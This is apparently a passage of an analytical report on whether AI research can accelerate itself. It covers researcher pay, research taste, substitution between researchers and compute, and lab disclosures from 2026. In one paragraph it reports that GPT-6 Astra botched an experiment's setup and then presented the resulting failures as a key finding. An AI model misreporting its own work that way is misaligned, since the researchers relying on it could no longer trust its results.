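Estimates of r based on staff numbers count every AI researcher equally, though their pay varies widely. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), a postdoc in AI (a researcher on a short contract after a doctorate) earned around $50,000 a year in May 2026. Most researchers at the leading companies earned about a million dollars, and a few stars earned more than $30 million, roughly 600 times a postdoc's pay. These figures are rough, and those for the stars come from news reports.

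The gap is smaller in government records, but it has grown quickly. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau data on their employers and earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, inflation-adjusted annual pay for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the top 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two groups widened from about $300,000 to about $1.5 million. The data end before the release of ChatGPT and leave out anyone who never published a paper.

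Pay is an unreliable measure of how much better the best AI researchers are, because it also depends on who employs them. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers' earnings rose by 63 per cent when they left a university for a company, relative to similar people who moved between universities, and changing employer cannot have made them that much better at research. They also found that the best-paid industry researchers earned twice as much as the best-paid academics in 2001 and five times as much in 2021. Some of that increase may reflect ability, because companies hired many able people away from universities.

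### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to very large differences in pay. This superstar effect occurs when one person's work can reach a big market and several less able people can't replace one who is more able. Recorded music meets both conditions. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from the streaming service Spotify in 2025, while four other very famous singers earned $5–25 million each. Few listeners would call her several times better than the others, but the millions who slightly prefer her can all play her songs instead at no extra cost.

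Truck drivers do not meet the first condition, because each can drive only one truck at a time. In American labour statistics, a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver, while for actors the ratio is 4.2.

AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT serves almost a billion users with the same few models, so one researcher's improvement reaches all of them. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year, and its product would be 0.2 per cent more valuable with the best researcher than with the second best. That difference is worth $40 million a year, so the company would rather pay the best researcher $30 million extra than lose them. If revenue then grows tenfold, the same 0.2 per cent is worth $400 million a year, although neither researcher has changed.

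Stars are also paid more because some know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will also pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Meta reportedly offered $100 million packages to researchers at OpenAI. Epoch AI compares this spending to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

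Pay also depends on how rare a star's ability is. If thousands of people were as good as today's stars, hiring one more would add little, and companies would have no reason to pay $30 million. The same would be true for a company that could copy its best researcher in software.

A researcher paid 100 times as much as another could therefore be only a few per cent better, or ten or more times better. This weakens one argument for an intelligence explosion, that an AI system equal to a $30 million researcher would speed up research far more than one equal to an average researcher. Epoch AI doubts that many people who expect an explosion rely on this argument, and the pay data do not show that the quality gap is small.

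### Research taste and scarce experiments

AI companies seem to value researchers most for their research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and of learning from the results. Epoch AI illustrates its value with a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of the ten and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they would learn the same two things.

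In this example, the very good researcher succeeds in two of every ten experiments, so would need fifteen experiments, and 50 per cent more computing power, to learn the three things the star learns from ten. Suppose the company spends $4 billion a year on experiments and the star directs 1.5 per cent of that, or $60 million. The very good researcher would need $90 million to learn as much. The star could therefore be worth an extra $30 million a year while being only one and a half times as good.

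In the same example, a second star would learn the same three things as the first and add nothing. Real researchers overlap less than this, but the example shows how returns to quality can be high in a field where returns to quantity are close to zero.

Research taste matters less when a company can run more experiments. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 ideas work, and that one researcher's choices succeed 10 per cent of the time and another's 5 per cent. If the company can run 40 tests, the first finds four working ideas and the second finds two. If it can test all 1,000, both find all 20.

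AI that writes code at low cost makes research taste more valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test but no more computing power to test them with. Good taste then substitutes for computing power, although estimates differ on how easily thinking in general can do the same.

### Estimates of the gap in taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to quantify taste, which it defines in its December 2025 forecast as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the forecast, the median researcher scores 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7. The logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, as Shockley thought the logarithm of publication counts did. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53.

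| Standard deviations above the median | How rare | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half of researchers are better | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 13 |
| 9 | 1 in 9 billion billion | 45 |

The forecast multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company completes, so progress would be 3.7 times as fast if every researcher had top taste instead of median taste. A company would need about 14 times as many researchers of median taste to get the same gain, if the parallelisation parameter, λ, is 0.5 and nothing else is scarce.

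The evidence for the gap between median and top researchers is the opinion of a few people in the field, and one of the group's surveys had only twelve respondents. A calculation from an earlier survey of researchers at AI companies gave a larger gap, a factor of about 6, between a company staffed entirely by top researchers and one staffed entirely by median ones. Both figures are about a hundredth of the pay gap between stars and postdocs, though that gap compares somewhat different people.

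The twelve answers do fit the assumption that taste grows exponentially with standard deviations. Respondents' estimates rose by about the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But the group calculated the standard deviations from rank, as test designers do with IQ scores, instead of measuring them, so the fit depends partly on that convention.

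The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has questioned whether the exponential holds far beyond the human range. If three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. (The table has 45 because it uses the more exact figure of 3.1 standard deviations.) Kwa said he had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times as good. The record of human research can't settle this, because only about 100 billion people have ever lived, too few to expect anyone that far above the median. The group replied that its forecast includes limits that slow the growth of taste at that level, and that the exponential is meant as an approximation near the human range.

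Kwa also objected to how the forecast combines researchers. It averages the taste of everyone in the company, so in a company of a thousand, replacing one median researcher with a star raises average taste by less than 0.3 per cent. A star who sets the direction for hundreds of colleagues must add more than that. In the extreme case, where the star chooses every experiment, the company's taste is 3.7 and a second star adds nothing. The group agreed that a different way of combining researchers would be better, but had not had time to build one.

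### Could taste improve itself?

Better research taste could speed up AI research, which could in turn produce AI with better taste. Kokotajlo calls the fastest version of this feedback loop a "Tastularity". In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, he suggests that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small differences have such large effects, human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. A population trillions of times larger would contain researchers ten times better than anyone alive, and machines that differ from human brains in size and experience by factors of up to a thousand could be better still. The feedback loop alone would then make taste improve faster and faster if each doubling took less time than the one before.

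The tenfold gap is much larger than the one in his group's later forecast, where the best researcher in a thousand is 2.2 times as good as one at the 90th percentile. The forecast assumes a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation, so a researcher ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile would be about one in 100 billion. Both numbers are guesses, but they can't both be right. The larger one may partly reflect the superstar effect, because people rate top researchers by their fame and results, which can differ far more than the researchers' judgement does.

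Under the forecast's median assumptions, the loop slows down. The taste of AI systems doubles each time software efficiency rises about 16-fold, but by then ideas have become harder to find, and each further proportional gain takes about 2.4 times as much research effort as before. Doubled taste supplies only twice the effort, so the next doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the group's simulations, which draw each assumption from a range, the doublings get faster instead.

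These median assumptions are close to the tipping point. If the best researcher in a thousand had 5.3 times the taste of the median researcher instead of 3.7, and everything else stayed the same, each standard deviation would be worth more, and taste would double often enough to keep pace with the growing difficulty. The gap of about 6 calculated from the earlier survey would put the forecast on the accelerating side. Whether taste could take off by itself therefore depends on which estimate is used, and both come from small surveys.

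A more basic objection is that taste comes from experience. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and this knowledge goes out of date as the field changes. Someone who knew in 2019 which tricks helped small language models might be wrong about models a thousand times larger. If taste needs a steady supply of new results, computing power would limit how fast it could improve, just as it limits the research itself.

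Ryan Greenblatt, who with Eli Lifland imagined the three AI companies described earlier, has suggested that a company could train AI systems to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of past experiments, large and small, and then check the predictions. No person could practise on so many. The systems could then skip experiments whose results were nearly certain and run those likely to teach the most. Greenblatt thinks that, with gains in taste, doubling software efficiency might increase effective AI research labour about 2.5 times, instead of the twofold gain from running more copies alone. He has no strong view on the size of the effect, and the old results would become less useful as the field changed.

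The gain from choosing experiments well is also limited. If a very good researcher learns something from two experiments in ten, perfect judgement could improve on that at most fivefold. The limit is higher if a few experiments are worth far more than the others. Kokotajlo argues that a researcher with enough taste would not need new experiments and could infer the next design from old results. That requires the old results to contain the answer. If nobody has trained a large model with a new method, results from small models may not show whether it works at scale.

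However, Kokotajlo points out that gains in taste would add to gains in speed, coding ability and the number of copies, and that together they might cross the threshold even if none could alone.

### Testing the taste of AI systems

The argument that AI taste could improve itself assumes that AI systems start with the taste of a top researcher. Tests so far suggest they do not.

TastyBench, an early test, used 38 papers from the first three months of 2024 on training language models by trial and error. Its developers ranked the papers by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months, then gave AI models the core idea of each paper and asked them to choose between the two papers in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025, predicted the ranking about equally badly. Longer summaries of 25 of the papers did not help. No people took the test,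 so it cannot show whether the models were worse than human researchers. Citations also reflect fame as well as merit.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, compared models with people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals on AI safety, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had clearly and confidently preferred one of the two. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 per cent of the time.

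Most of the leading models did no better than chance, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, so even this result is barely above guessing. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, which suggests that it had some judgement.

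The models' mistakes were partly superficial. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

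*TASTE* also gives some reason to doubt that researchers share the same taste. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of their peers only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The proposals may have been too similar, since a single AI system wrote them all. But experienced researchers may also disagree about what makes a good experiment, in which case the 3.7-fold figure wrongly treats taste as a single scale. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the experts could score badly.

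Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

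A few weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they lacked an important part of taste, even if they wrote code well.

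A much larger trial shows what research looks like when there is plenty of labour and little taste. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 AI agents that spent 12 weeks on AI research. People set broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments and published 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity and lower for novelty and significance. Only 20 per cent of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. In a separate trial, agents achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from a training method that people had invented, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

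Without guidance, the 936 agents clustered around small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, as Trammell expected of AI researchers that think alike. Another thousand such agents would therefore probably have added much less than the first. Better judgement about what to study might have added more, even with fewer agents.

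## Four AI companies: can researchers stand in for computing power?

AI agents can already propose experiments faster than any company can run them. A company's gain from having a hundred times as many AI researchers therefore depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. With a fixed stock of machines, research effort has an upper limit only if σ is below 1.

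Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, pay, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind.

### Reading σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company gives each researcher more of it, and σ measures how much more:

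ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is the computing power used for research, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies then give each researcher 100 times as much, σ is 2. If they give each researcher only about three times as much, σ is 0.5. Across the four companies, the slope that estimates σ was 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes.

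But the number of experiments researchers can run may matter more than their total computing power. An idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a huge one, so some experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, which grow every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they measured as its research computing power divided by the computing power it used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but zero is well within the margin of error, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

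A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can produce both results. Its wages stay the same, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, its largest training run grows a thousandfold, and it gives each researcher 1,000 times as much computing power. Measured in raw computing power, a tenfold fall in price led to a thousandfold rise in use per researcher, so σ is 3. But near-frontier experiments also grow a thousandfold, so each costs 100 times as much, and the company still buys the same number per researcher. Measured in experiments, a hundredfold rise in price led to no change in use per researcher, so σ is zero.

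Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and the method:

| Version | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

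They describe all these results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but 0.89 and the main estimate are on opposite sides of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

One statistical result favors the version with experiments. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ fell sharply. The data on experiments are poor, however, which weakens this evidence.

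### The assumed one-third

None of the four companies publishes how much computing power it uses for research. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so a company that could run a hundred in 2016 and only five in 2024 would appear unchanged. Whitfill and Wu say that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the training figure on both sides of the equation, which produces some of the close fit (the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation) and makes the estimate look better than it is.

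The other figures are rough too. The staff counts include people in operations and sales. Financial statements give reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but the rest come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Training computing power comes from public estimates, and a year without a major model is assigned the previous year's estimate. One reader calculated that this method puts OpenAI's research computing for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An error of constant size would not affect σ, but outsiders don't know whether the error is constant.

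The calculation also treats all researchers as equally good. Even a reliable σ from these data would describe the effect of hiring more people, but an AI system that thinks faster or chooses better experiments might replace more computing power than extra staff did.

### Three conditions for self-accelerating progress

σ matters because it determines how hard it is for AI progress to speed itself up. Whitfill and Wu imagine a company whose AI can do everything its researchers do, while its machines and human staff stay fixed. Whether the growth rate of progress then keeps rising depends on φ (how past progress affects the next advance), λ (how the pace responds to research effort) and γ, the weight of computing power in research effort. The last column of the table uses φ = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and γ = ⅔.

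| Elasticity of substitution | Progress accelerates if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so it accelerates |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.77, so it slows |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.6, so it slows |

When σ is above 1, AI researchers can replace missing computing power, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to their number. Progress accelerates if the returns parameter, r, is above 1, meaning that the gain from more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

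When σ equals 1, extra AI researchers always help, but because the number of machines is fixed, only the share 1−γ of their contribution counts. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of AI research spending at about two thirds, in which case r would have to exceed 3. Among the central estimates for software given earlier, only the one for programs that solve logical puzzles is that high.

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of machines caps research effort, and adding AI researchers eventually achieves almost nothing. Progress can then accelerate only if each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. In contrast, the chip industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep its growth rate steady.

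Even where the conditions hold, these models may overstate how fast progress would become, because in them it becomes infinitely fast within a finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time needed to complete the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That time can't shrink to zero while each loop includes a training run of several months, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

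### The ceiling when thinking and machines are complements

If σ is below 1, one can calculate how high the ceiling is. Economists often write the formula with ρ = (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. With equal weights, research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose both inputs equal 1 today, and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5 = 32.

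Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the ceiling for a range of values:

| ρ | σ | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |

A company would approach the ceiling very slowly. At ρ = −0.2, 100 times as much thinking multiplies research effort by 6, 1,000 times as much by 10, and 100,000 times as much by 20.

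Davidson's figures are on the generous side, for two reasons. He equates research effort with the pace of progress, which sets λ at 1. If λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort limits pace to 5.7. He also gives researchers and computing power equal weight. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, the ceiling on effort drops from 32 to 7.6.

### Davidson's objections

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had used a σ of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of roughly 6. Davidson thinks such estimates are weak evidence about AI research, because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, while automated researchers might change a company's ratio by a factor of thousands. Studies over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because a factory that suddenly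 gets more workers can't use them well at first but eventually reorganises around them. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

He also considers the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He has talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, such as designing better and smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and making all the code run faster. Based on this, he finds a ceiling below 10 hard to believe and one below 30 somewhat doubtful, which is the main reason he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His opinion is informed, but it is still an opinion about the quantity in dispute.

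His best argument is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper as well as researchers. If the efficiency of algorithms, A, doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs to research effort then grow with A, and the formula becomes

pace = θ · A^φ · F(A·K, A·L)^λ = θ · A^(φ+λ) · F(K, L)^λ

The ceiling no longer applies, and progress accelerates whenever φ + λ is above 1, whatever σ is. This result assumes that efficiency improves equally for experiments, which are mostly training, and for AI researchers, which are trained models being run. If one improves more slowly and σ is below 1, it will limit the gains from the other.

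The sceptic answers that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power needed for near-frontier experiments. They also raise the ability of the largest model the company can train, and if a useful experiment has to keep up with that model, the efficiency gain cancels out. Davidson replies that the world's largest training runs have grown much faster than its total stock of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it is weaker than it looks, because the leading companies could have kept up their own experiments by spending more, and the number of researchers was growing over the same years. A company could also stop making its models more capable for a while and train the same model with less and less computing power, in which case the gain would not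 cancel.

Davidson concludes that computing power probably wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion in its early stages, because for any ρ between −0.2 and 0 the predictions hardly differ until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the effect of ρ. With a thousand times as much thinking, research effort rises tenfold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, and a threefold difference in the pace of AI progress is important. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training computing power (actual computing power multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

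### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt argues against the formula using the same growth in computing power that he and Lifland cited. He estimates that the number of researchers grew by only three or four orders of magnitude while computing power for experiments grew by about eight. If the two were poor substitutes, he argues, one of them should have become useless.

Suppose ρ = −0.4 and the inputs have equal weight today. When there was a hundred-millionth of today's computing power and a thousandth of today's researchers, doubling the number of researchers would then have raised research effort by 0.6 per cent. Greenblatt thinks extra researchers were obviously useful even when there was far less computing power than now. The formula is also symmetrical, so someone with the same staff and an abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would speed up research only about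 sixfold.

A low σ also implies that companies will spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing power as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

A big change in the ratio of machines to people proves little by itself, because their relative price also changed enormously. Unless σ is exactly zero, companies will buy relatively more of whatever becomes relatively cheaper. Estimating σ requires comparing the two changes, which is why the regression on the four companies was worth doing.

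Davidson accepted Greenblatt's objection to the version that uses raw computing power, and moved his own estimate of ρ closer to zero. He thinks the version that uses near-frontier experiments still holds. He guesses that the number of such experiments a company can run has stayed about the same or fallen a little, while the number of researchers, adjusted for duplicated work and less able recruits, has grown perhaps tenfold. With those changes and ρ at −0.4, doubling the number of researchers today would still raise research effort by about 20 per cent, which is believable. This version also fits the growth in spending on computing power, because each experiment costs more than it used to.

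### More copies and more capable AI

The ceilings so far assume that AI can do all the thinking. In Tadepalli's model, where AI can do only some research tasks, people are a second bottleneck, which eases as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. If AI can do half of them, and σ between tasks is 0.61, unlimited AI labour multiplies the research that a given human staff can do by at most 6. If AI can do nine tenths, the limit is about 370.

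This limit could rise quickly. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of software and research tasks AI models can complete doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. But a company that automates more tasks without adding machines must spread the same machines over more work. Research moves towards the higher limit only if greater efficiency lets the company run more copies of the AI.

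This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that σ is below 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review), economists calculate that automating as little as 13 per cent of tasks could set off explosive growth, but only if σ is 1, which rules out bottlenecks from the tasks that people still do. They believe such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation could offset them.

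Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In the model, machines only run AI researchers, who never wait for an experiment to finish. The finding that acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of simulations therefore doesn't show whether limited computing power for experiments would prevent it. σ accounts for only 2 per cent of the uncertainty in the simulations, but this is the σ between research tasks, and the simulations only use values up to 0.83, so the figure doesn't mean that substitution hardly matters.

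### Innovations that only show their worth at scale

Computing power could also hold back progress in a way that no value of σ between researchers and experiments describes, because some innovations save more computing power in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes tests that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 operations (single calculations), the Transformer reached the same performance with 6.3 times less computing power. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but the LSTM tests stopped below 10^17, six orders of magnitude short of that size.

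Most of the total saving came from the move to the Transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Much of what analysts have measured as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ideas as computing budgets rose. If a company's computing budget were fixed, that benefit would stop growing, however many AI researchers it had.

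Such innovations are also hard to find with little compute. An idea that helps only at scale looks mediocre in a small test. The opposite also happens, and Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The best practical reason to think that near-frontier experiments matter is that small tests can mislead in these ways.

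Epoch AI thinks scale explains only part of software progress. The tests account for an improvement of about 2.2 times a year, while its best guess for the total is around ten times a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Better training data probably explains a good part of the rest. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computing power to train. If AI researchers could keep improving data in this way, they might get round the limit, although this method still requires someone to have trained the larger model.

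The Epoch AI article predicts strong bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of nearly the same event, so the two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing power. If that investment slows, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete slows too. The model rules out an explosion from software alone by assumption, so this result isn't evidence for a bottleneck.

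### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of the facts these arguments lack. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

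Figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, show how much of the recent gain in capability came after pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on an index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149.

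This is good evidence that models can improve a lot without much larger training runs, and it weakens the idea that recent software progress was mostly a side effect of scale. It is much weaker evidence that thinking can replace computing power in research. Training a model may take few operations because the company used far more on experiments to find out how, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If training runs grow slowly while the computing power available for research grows quickly, researchers can run more near-frontier experiments, and a σ near zero would be less of a constraint than it seemed in 2025. The disclosure also casts doubt on the data from the four companies, which relied on public estimates of training computing power.

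METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's internal data than any other outsider. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training computing power as the reason Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how closely METR looked at experiments.

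### Experiments that could settle it

In a note on the economics of AI that improves AI, METR (2026) lists possible bottlenecks, including data, training, running models and experiments, and finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them. It asks AI companies to release more data. Yearly figures on how a company divides its computing power between research and training would replace the assumed one-third.

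Better records would still show only what companies chose to do. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers computing budgets of random sizes, which would show directly how much extra computing power speeds up their work. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, which requires varying the amount of thinking as well as the budget. Suppose some teams get 100 times as much thinking as others, at each of two budgets, one 10 times the other. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the extra thinking doubles research effort at the small budget and multiplies it by 10 at the large one. With a σ of 2, it multiplies effort by 30 at the small budget and by 10 at the large one. So if extra thinking multiplies effort by more at the larger budget, thinking and computing power are complements, and if it multiplies effort by less, they are substitutes. A company can't hire 100 times as many people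 for a trial, but it can vary the number of its AI agents at will.

Another test, suggested by Ho and Whitfill, is to check how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Epoch AI would like larger versions of the Transformer tests, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and measure the effect. If small tests predicted the results of large ones well, companies could replace most near-frontier experiments with small ones, and most of the case for the pessimistic estimate of σ would be gone.

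These tests are expensive because checking whether an idea works at the frontier takes a training run of frontier size. Only a handful of companies can afford one, and they have little reason to publish the result. A trial lasting a few weeks would also be biased towards finding a bottleneck if Jones is right that organisations need time to make good use of extra labour.

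## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what AI agents changed

Estimates of how easily thinking can replace computing power have relied on outsiders' guesses about what AI companies buy. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much work AI agents do for their research teams. Most of these figures measure activity, such as running time or lines of code, rather than discoveries. A more important measure is the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what one researcher gets done, leaving out the company's computing power. This contributes to the research speedup, the factor by which overall progress accelerates after accounting for all bottlenecks. If agents save researchers hours that they then spend waiting for machines, the speedup could be close to 1 however fast the agents are.

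### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's fullest account is *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had run for less total time than its staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

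The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, it counts all agents running simultaneously, including those started by other agents, and equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. If a researcher sets five agents on the same bug and keeps one answer, the running time of all five counts. A better model that fixed the bug in half the time would lower the figure. So it shows how heavily researchers use agents, but not how much the agents contribute.

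The number of experiments per experimenter is more closely tied to discovery, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents. If researchers try their most promising ideas first, they probably also learn less from the extra experiments than from the earlier ones.

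OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Output of every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge results. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines.

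Agents' success rate also rose between January and July, according to an AI classifier that judged their work. Yet in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once, so agents could not yet do most work of this length alone. The researchers may still have saved a lot of time if they made five-minute corrections rather than spending an hour debugging with the agent, but OpenAI did not report how long the interventions took.

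Some of the best evidence that agents removed a bottleneck is informal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Even so, OpenAI expects progress to rise less than its activity figures, because work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

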